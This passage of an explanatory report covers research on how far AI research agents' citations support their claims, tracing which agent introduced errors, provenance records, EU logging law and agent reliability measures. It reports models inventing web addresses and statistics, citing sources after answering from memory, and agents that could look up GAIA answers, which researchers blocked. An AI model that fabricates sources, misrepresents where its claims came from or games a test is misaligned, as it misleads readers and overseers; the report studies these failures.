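| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

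For all 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at least 94% of links opened and over 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of cited sentences that their sources supported ranged from 39% to 77%. At those rates, a report with 40 cited sentences would have between 9 and 24 unsupported ones. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report.

Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. Stronger models released since then still hallucinate. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, even when given the source document.

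### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls to see whether more research makes citations more accurate. The table gives the share of citations that supported their sentences.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
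| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude, while at least 92% of links still opened and at least 92% of pages were still on topic. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine mixes up which fact came from where. The drop may also occur because an agent with two tool calls writes a short report with a few simple statements, while one with 150 makes more specific claims. A test that fixed the length of the report and varied only the amount of searching would help separate the two explanations.

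The evidence for a decline is much stronger for GPT-5.4 than for Claude. The researchers don't give the number of citations, but Claude's percentages are consistent with samples of about 40 to 50 at most settings, so its drop from 74% at 10 calls to 58% at 150 could be chance. GPT-5.4's percentages are consistent with about 100 citations at 10 calls and 120 at 150. Its drop from 46% to 17% is too large to be chance unless the citations came from only a few reports.

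The main comparison may also have used only 30 questions per model. The paper says there were 130 questions, but each model's share of successful reports is a multiple of 1/30, which doesn't fit 130 questions per model.

### Could the method make support look worse than it is?

Several choices in the scoring could lower the figures. The judge gives a sentence a failing score of 0 if the page contradicts it or lacks the facts, and also if the judge is uncertain.

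The program that pairs sentences with links also assigns a link at the end of a passage to all the earlier sentences in that passage that have no link of their own. Suppose the shop's report says: "Returns are rising. Most customers blame poor fit. They send back 30% of clothing bought online", with one link at the end. If the agent meant the link only for the last sentence, the other two may fail the check. Many readers would make the same assumption as the program, so these failures partly reflect a real fault in the report. But the rule penalises a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph more than a model that links every sentence, which makes comparisons between models less fair.

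The judge also considers each page separately. If one page gives the 30% and another gives the year, a sentence that combines them fails against both. *Dr.Credit* (2026) avoids this with a judge that can assess several cited pages together and rates support as none, partial or full.

Cutting the page text could cause the most serious distortion. For the topic check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a limit for the support check. If they applied the same one, the judge would have treated every figure beyond it as missing.

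Other choices make support look better. A sentence passes if the page is merely "consistent" with it, and sentences without citations aren't counted. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also measures missing citations, by giving a score of 0 to any sentence that needs a citation and lacks one.

The judge's own mistakes could push the result either way. The researchers adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but they don't name the model or report how often it agreed with people. If the judge rejects a share $a$ of the supported sentences and accepts a share $b$ of the unsupported ones, the true rate of support $s$ follows from the observed rate $o$:

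$$s=\frac{o-b}{1-a-b}.$$

For GPT-5.4, $o$ is 0.477. The true rate would be 57% if the judge were strict ($a=0.20$, $b=0.05$) and 37% if it were lenient ($a=0.05$, $b=0.20$).

If the true rate were 90%, the judge would have had to wrongly reject 47% of the supported sentences. That is unlikely if the judge read whole pages, but possible if it saw only the beginning of long ones. Other evidence also suggests that the problem is real. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from their sources.

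### Links to pages that never existed

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because the model invented the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch separated the two in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026). They requested each cited address and, if it didn't open, looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They took an archived copy as evidence that the page had once existed and classed addresses without one as hallucinated.

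Across ten models and agents, mostly from 2025, 5% to 18% of the web addresses cited didn't open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Google's research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per question, of which 13.3% were probably invented. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question, of which 10.1% didn't open, but most of those had once been real pages. A fresher search index would help with pages that have disappeared, while invented addresses need a different fix, such as allowing the agent to cite only pages it has opened.

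The archive test counts a real page as invented if the page has gone offline and the archive never saved it. This error makes the estimates too high, although Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds.

A later audit found fewer invented links. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Depending on the platform, 0.3% to 2.0% of the links from search results were probably invented. In a separate test of three newer models, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the range was 0.1% to 1.8%.

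Some of this difference comes from how the studies counted invented addresses. Amani and colleagues counted an address as invented only if the website reported that the page did not exist and the archive had no copy. Rao and colleagues also counted timeouts and most other errors. Everyday conversations are also easier than long reports, so the two studies don't show how much the models improved.

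Invented web addresses are fairly easy to catch. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a website blocked it, but most of the unclassified addresses in a sample were live. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept giving addresses that the program had flagged.

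References to scholarly papers can be much worse. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), 55.4% of responses gave a title that the researchers' search could not find, and only 30.9% gave a verifiable reference. *GauntletScore* describes a case in which a US court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious.

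Checking that a cited source exists doesn't show whether it is on the right subject. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the valid citations by one research system, InternAgent-1.5, were to sources from unrelated fields.

Amani and colleagues also found that the link directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Other claims had support from a different link in the same answer, or from a page the agent had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of these pages. Some of the failures in the PwC study may therefore be misplaced links to facts the agent did find. Finding which component caused an unsupported sentence requires the record of the agent's run.

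### Citing the exact passage

Passage-level citation returns the relevant source sentence with the answer, so the reader doesn't have to search a long page for it. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one such system. A developer supplies the documents, and the software splits them into sentences. As the model writes, it marks the sentences each statement is based on. The software then copies those sentences from the document and returns them with their position, such as a page number.

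Because the software copies the quotation, the model can't invent or reword it. According to Anthropic, the feature cites only documents and locations that the developer supplied. Endex, which makes an agent for financial firms, reported in Anthropic's announcement (2025) that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0%.

The feature can't guarantee that the passage supports the statement. Suppose the shop's policy says, "Customers can return sale items within 30 days for store credit." The agent might cite this sentence and tell a customer that she will get her money back. The reply is wrong even though the quotation is genuine, but an employee who compares the two can spot the mistake in seconds. Anthropic also warns developers to check that each extracted value has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one.

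A short quotation can leave out an important condition stated in the next sentence. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Web search tool* limited quoted text to 150 characters.

A model may not have got a statement from the passage it cites, even if the passage supports it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this on six small open models by changing a value, such as a date, in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that still gives the original value is relying on memory instead of the passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, and the four larger models cited passages for these answers about as often as for the others. The share also depended on the change, rising for one model from 4.6% when the date moved by a few years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century.

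A refund agent with this fault could state last year's rule from memory and cite this year's policy. Abbas and colleagues found that standard support checkers did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. But the altered passages no longer contained the remembered date, so a good checker should have flagged the conflict. The result suggests that these checkers miss changed dates, which a team can easily test for in its own judge.

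### The source exists, the source says it, and it is true

A sentence can pass every citation check and still be false. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a chatbot that was asked for India's share of the world's merchant seafarers. It found an industry website that put the share at 10–12% and answered 10%. The auditors counted this as an error because the BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%. The website existed and supported the answer, so the dispute was about which source was right. A sentence can also be true when its cited source doesn't support it. For example, customers may really return 30% of clothing bought online, even if the linked article never mentions it.

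*CompareDR* (2026) uses a judge that gives separate verdicts on whether the cited page supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. A page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction.

A dead link is a good reason to lower a sentence's confidence score, because the reader can't verify the sentence there, but a working link is hardly a reason to raise it. In the main PwC test, almost all of GPT-5.4's links opened, but only 48% of the cited pages supported their sentences. Knowing that a page is on topic raises the chance of support only from 48% to $0.477/0.937\approx51\%$, assuming that only on-topic pages can support a sentence.

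Support matters more, and some checkers return it as a probability $s$. Turning that into the probability that the sentence is true requires two further numbers: how often supported sentences from this kind of source are true, $r$, and how often unsupported ones are, $u$. Then

$$P(\text{true})=s\,r+(1-s)\,u.$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.9 and $u$ is 0.5. If the source is a national statistics office with $r=0.98$, the sentence has a 93% chance of being true. If the source is an anonymous forum with $r=0.6$, the chance is 59%, although the citation is equally good.

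A team can estimate $r$ and $u$ by checking a sample of sentences against independent evidence. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), which deals with misleading documents, includes instructions for an agent to search for other sources that confirm a document's main claim and to check whether the institution named in the document publishes such work. These sources have to be independent, since ten websites that copied the same press release provide no more evidence than one.

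## Finding which agent introduced an unsupported claim

In some research systems, one agent searches the web, another writes notes and a third assembles the report, each working mostly from what the others pass on. Checking a claim in the finished report against its source can show that the claim is unsupported, but not which agent introduced it.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding which agent introduced an unsupported claim. They tried it on MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a benchmark for research reports in May 2026. In AI-Q, a searcher collects text from web pages, researchers turn it into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report.

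### Testing each agent against its own inputs

The method compares an agent's sentence only with what that agent received. It assumes that the inputs are correct, so it doesn't blame an agent for a mistake it inherited. A language model, GPT-5 mini, makes the judgements in four stages:

1. Find every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
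2. Set aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. Look for a citation on the sentence itself. If there is none, the error is uncited output.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is insufficient citations.

Hirsch and colleagues give an example of each error from AI-Q's runs.

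| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food, and added points that were not in its inputs. |
| Uncited input reliance | The orchestrator explained how some investment models show which data they relied on. Part of the explanation came from a researcher's note without a citation. |
| Uncited output | A note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator repeated the plan but dropped the citation. |
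| Insufficient citations | A researcher wrote that PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release supports the $1 billion, but the percentage came from other documents. |

A hallucination in this sense can be true. Some of the points the orchestrator added about the Japanese study appear in the study, so they may have come from the model's training data.

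If a sentence passes all four stages, the method moves back to the agent that wrote its supporting passages and tests those passages. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

One of AI-Q's reports stated that the US Space Force planned to add tracking data on objects near the Moon to shared databases, and cited real articles. The orchestrator had taken this claim from a researcher's note, and the researcher had taken it from an answer written by the search tool. None of the pages behind that answer mentioned the plan. The orchestrator and the researcher had each relayed their input accurately, so the method attributed the unsupported claim to the search tool.

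### Where the errors arose

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The table shows how often each part of AI-Q made an error, and how many of the errors in the final reports the method traced to that part.

| Part of AI-Q | Outputs with an error | Share of errors in final reports |
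|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | none |
| Searcher, written answers | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

About 30% of the errors AI-Q's orchestrator made in the final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. Across all of the system's agents, hallucinations made up 31% of errors.

The researcher made errors more than twice as often as the orchestrator but received far less of the blame, partly because some of its faulty sentences never reached the report and the orchestrator could also read the original snippets. The search also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error, so if a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator gets the blame. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator did something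 wrong, even if another agent had already made a mistake.

The gap between 3.8% for copied snippets and 70.8% for notes is a good argument for passing on original text, but it overstates the benefit of copying because a snippet can fail the test only by losing context it needs, while a note can fail in four ways. The researcher also ran on a much smaller model than the orchestrator.

Paraphrasing a single page can also introduce few errors. MS-Agent's summaries of individual pages had errors in 0.9% of sentences, even though a small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote them. The rate was 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which used the open model gpt-oss-20b throughout. Agents that combined several sources had error rates between 16.8% and 92.5%.

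TrajectoryKit's orchestrator had the highest of those rates, and it often attached an invented statistic to a real source. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open, so some of its errors may need only a formatting fix.

To check the method, people labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. The method gave the same label for 76% of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 86%. Tracing an error back through two agents requires two correct verdicts. If each has an independent 76% chance of being right, both will be right 58% of the time. The method is accurate enough to show a developer which agent to examine first, but any single verdict needs checking.

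The fourth stage may also be too strict. If a note cites two pages that each prove a claim and the orchestrator keeps only one, the method discards that note and may report insufficient citations. This could inflate the error rates of individual agents. This strictness matters less for the final reports, because there the method traces only sentences that have already failed a check against their sources.

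### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two separate changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations. Citation precision in the table is roughly the share of citations that are relevant to their sentences.

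| Version of AI-Q | Sentences with support | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised support by about 5 percentage points without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors on the support figures are 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance, but both changes are easy enough to try anyway.

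The added instruction seems to have reduced the orchestrator's citation errors but not its hallucinations. Citation errors fell from 70% to 60% of its errors, so the share of hallucinations rose from 30% to 40%. Combining these shares with the support figures suggests that its citation errors fell from about 21 to 14 per 100 sentences, while its hallucinations stayed at about 9. These estimates are rough because the original shares come from only 20 questions.

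### Finding the faulty step in a run

A single agent's run can also go wrong long before the final answer. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the step that caused the error. Its 693 runs came from seven agent systems and averaged 7.6 steps, and 443 of them ended in a plausible but wrong answer.

They define a responsible step by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let $y$ be the agent's answer, $y^*$ the right answer and $y^{(t)}$ the answer after correcting step $t$ and redoing the later steps. The step to find is the earliest one that would have saved the run:

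$$t^*=\min\{t: y\neq y^* \text{ and } y^{(t)}=y^*\}.$$

If the refund agent copies the wrong order number in step 2 and pays the wrong customer in step 5, a method that looks for the earliest error picks step 2. Hirsch and colleagues' method works backwards and stops at the last agent to make an error, so the two methods can trace the failure to different parts of the same run. Knowing the earliest error is more useful for preventing a failure, while knowing the last one shows where a final check could have caught it.

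Human annotators identified the faulty steps by reading the runs alongside worked solutions. They agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases before discussing their disagreements.

The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the failed runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. It did best on reasoning errors (64.4%) and worst on errors in tool use (14.6%), such as a missing call or a wrong argument. The five commercial models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19.4%, while GPT-5's 4.9% was below the 7.2% expected from guessing.

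A wrong tool call can be hard to spot because it may return a normal result, and a missing call leaves no record. For these errors, a program that compares the order number in each call with the one in the customer's message is probably a better check than a model that reads the whole run.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Showing it the run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's best result, but used more than three times as many tokens.

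These figures probably understate how well models would do on ordinary failures. Liu and colleagues discarded every run where four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed about the outcome and the faulty step, which removed many of the easy cases. All 13 models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

### What a provenance record must contain

Tracing an error depends on having saved a provenance record during the run, which lists the sources, tool results and steps behind an output. Suppose a report for the owner of the refund shop contains the sentence "Customers returned 24% of the jackets bought in October." A record for that figure could look like the following example, which uses invented numbers.

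| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and version | Orders database, copy saved on 3 November at 02:00 |
| Time of the query | 3 November, 09:14 |
| Query | Count the jackets bought from 1 to 31 October, and count how many have the status "returned" |
| Rows | The identifiers of the 412 matching purchases |
| Tool result | 412 bought, 99 returned |
| Calculation | 99 / 412 = 24.0% |
| Link to the claim | The calculation supports the second sentence of the report |

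By 20 November, customers may have returned another 19 jackets. An employee who runs the same query on the current database will then get 118 out of 412, or 29%, and might conclude that the agent invented its figure. The recorded database version and query time prevent this mistake. The query shows whether the count includes exchanges, and the row identifiers let the employee check individual purchases. For a web page, the exact passage serves the same purpose as the rows and is saved in case the page changes.

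The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general model for such records called PROV. Its basic parts are entities, activities and agents. The saved database and the sentence are entities, the query and the calculation are activities, and the agent is the person, organisation or program responsible for them.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents need more than this, because a record of how a system produced a report doesn't show why a claim in it should be believed. They describe a report by The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers, which claimed that training had become more efficient although the experiment had used 23% more computation. The logs showed what the system had run, but evaluators needed hours to work out how that result had led to the claim.

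The proposed graph connects sources to claims through the reasoning in between. Each source has an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a time, and each claim has its wording and its position in the report. For each piece of reasoning, the graph records its type and the model that produced it. Links also have types, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting link has a strength between 0 and 1. A figure from a database would need extra fields for the query and the version.

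Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for such a record:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a chosen threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

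The first is the easiest to calculate and the easiest to satisfy without improving anything, because a system can link every claim to an irrelevant page. Calculating the third requires someone to find all the conflicts, including the ones the system missed.

### Testing whether a source affected the answer

A log can prove that an agent received a passage, but not that the passage affected its answer. Abbas and colleagues found that models sometimes answer from memory and cite a passage anyway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls such citations post-rationalized.

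*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows how loosely a citation can be connected to an answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

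Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims in three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% in a set based on other web pages. Some of these moves are not clearly mistakes, because the added words make the passage look more like real evidence.

A more direct test is to remove a source and run the agent again. Suppose the refund agent reads the returns policy and the order record, then refuses a refund. If it refuses in nine out of ten new runs with the policy and in only two out of ten without it, the policy almost certainly mattered. If it refuses nine times either way, the policy probably had little effect. The test needs runs with the policy too, because an agent's decisions can vary by chance.

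Khan and Bhuyan found another reason to include such a control. In one version of their experiment, they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited this passage in 100% of cases without the added words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them. Without the control, the second figure would look like a strong effect.

If the model's token probabilities are available, the test doesn't require any new answers. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) measures how much less likely the original output $y$, with $n$ tokens, becomes when one part $d$ of the earlier run $C$ is missing:

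$$s(d)=\frac{1}{n}\bigl[\ln P(y\mid C)-\ln P(y\mid C\setminus\{d\})\bigr].$$

If the refund decision is the single token "no", and removing the policy lowers that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is $\ln(0.9/0.2)\approx1.50$. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses almost the same formula for documents. It argues that similar wording between a document and the answer is poor evidence of influence, because any document on the right topic will resemble the answer.

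A low score doesn't prove that a source was irrelevant. If the policy also appears in the shop's FAQ, removing either copy may change nothing, while removing both would change the decision. The agent may also have repeated the policy in a later step, so removing the source doesn't remove the information unless the later steps are also removed or rerun.

Comparing sources only with each other can also credit a source that had little effect on the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that turns the positive scores into shares and credits any of $k$ passages whose share is at least $1/k$. If any score is positive, at least one passage must pass, even if removing it barely changes the answer. It is therefore necessary to check how much removing a passage changes the answer, as well as its share.

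*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues against using removal at all, because it can put an agent in a situation that would never occur in normal use. A refund agent that finds no policy might hand the case to an employee, which reveals little about how it uses the policy when it has one. The paper instead considers sampling a step again, forcing a different action or tool result, or changing the context or how the agent chooses actions. For example, the shop could change the return period from 30 days to 60 and see whether the agent now approves the refund.

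All of these tests depend on the record of the run. To repeat a decision made partway through, the shop needs the model version, the instructions and everything the agent had received up to that point, plus a test copy of its own systems.

### What EU law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act sets logging rules only for high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

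The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help providers and users monitor it in operation. The article specifies in detail what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

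These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 12, but it allows the Commission to limit the requirement for some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

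Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a link from each claim to its evidence, so a bank could keep a log that meets the legal requirements and still be unable to show which document led its agent to reject a loan. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the article more strictly. It argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are inadequate where people and AI share the work, because many failures arise from unclear roles or poor oversight.

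Article 19, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. A bank that relied on a provider's six-month minimum may be unable to trace a loan decision that a customer challenges after eight months.

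## Testing 15 models for consistency, robustness and predictability

A provenance record explains a single run. Before the refund shop lets its agent work without review, it also needs to know whether the agent would handle the same request the same way tomorrow, in another customer's wording, or when a database returns errors. An average success rate doesn't measure this.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured the consistency, robustness and predictability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

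| Dimension | Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little the cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate |
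| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats change |
| | Wording | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The agents worked on the 165 GAIA assistant tasks and on τ-bench, in which they serve simulated airline customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds. In τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the correct one. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel.

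The researchers planned to run each task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its text generation, which they acknowledge may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

### Four successes in five runs

Rabanser and colleagues first score each task separately. If an agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

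$$(2s-1)^2.$$

The agent's overall score is the average of its scores on all tasks. A task with four successes in five runs has $s=0.8$ and a score of $(1.6-1)^2=0.36$. One success in five also gives 0.36, two or three give 0.04, and five or none give 1.

Testing an agent over only a few runs makes it look more consistent than it is. With $K$ runs and a true success rate $p$, the expected score is $(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)/K$. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time should score 0 on it, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

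The study's preprint used a different formula, which gave 0 to every task whose runs had mixed outcomes. Four readers reported the mistake, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. The preprint's consistency figures can't be compared with the current ones.

### Why two agents with the same average can differ

Suppose the shop receives 100 kinds of request equally often and tests two agents on them. The first always succeeds on 80 kinds and always fails on the other 20. The second succeeds 80% of the time on every kind.

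| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency, with many runs | 1 | 0.36 |
| Kinds of request that succeed in all of five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Kinds of request that succeed at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the usual names for the last two rows, which are pass^k for the chance of succeeding in all $k$ runs and pass@k for the chance of succeeding at least once.

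The shop can send the 20 difficult kinds of request to employees and let the first agent handle the rest alone. It can't do this with the second agent, which fails one time in five on every kind of request. To use that agent without review, the shop would need a confidence score that identifies which runs went wrong. But if an employee checks every result and can ask for another attempt, the second agent is more useful, because it almost always succeeds eventually.

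Real models differ in this way too. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The tasks included refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Average success | Tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs | Share of successful runs that came from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
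| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 25% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Astra succeeded on every attempt for 46.9% of the tasks, compared with only 17.6% for Kimi. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so a demonstration of only its best attempts would greatly overstate its reliability.

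Many failed runs ended normally, after actions that were valid in themselves. A shop that looked only for error messages would miss these failures.

The choice between two coding agents can also depend on whether someone reviews their work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 difficult programming tasks, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, not a statistically significant difference. Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36, but Opus did so in all five runs on only 9 tasks, compared with 15 for Astra. A team that picks the best of five patches might therefore prefer Opus, while one that needs consistent results might prefer Astra. The difference between 9 and 15 tasks could still be due to chance, and neither agent is close to reliable enough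 to handle tasks this hard unsupervised.

### Did reliability improve?

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight to get one reliability score. For predictability, they use only the Brier measure. According to Princeton, the models' average success on the two benchmarks ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their reliability scores ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that 24 months of releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

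The next table compares three models on τ-bench, using Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the corresponding pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| AUROC | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
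| Brier measure | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Reliability score | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed about 80% of the time but still got a reliability score of 0.70. This high starting score makes any later improvement look small.

Outcome consistency has a similar problem, because an agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always succeeds. The published success rates fit three runs per task (78 in total) but not five. Assuming three runs, the consistency figures imply that Haiku had mixed results on 7 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 6 and GPT-5.5 on 5. The success rates then imply that Haiku succeeded every time on 1 to 3 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19.

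The last change is a substantial improvement for an airline that wants to automate these tasks, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. GPT-5.2 completed 11.8% of their tasks in all 20 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 46.9%, while average success rose only from 46.3% to 58.3%. The conclusion that reliability has hardly improved therefore depends on how the researchers measured it, and it may not hold for models released after the study.

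The GAIA results give more support to the pessimistic view. According to Princeton's GAIA page, GPT-5.5 succeeded 62.8% of the time, with an outcome consistency of only 0.60. The researchers suggest that open-ended tasks allow more kinds of failure. Before the final tests, they blocked several ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including through copies on public websites. An agent that looks up the answers would seem both accurate and consistent.

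Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. The agents also tended to take similar actions from run to run, but in a different order. The change in order matters little to a customer, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

### Better calibration, uneven discrimination

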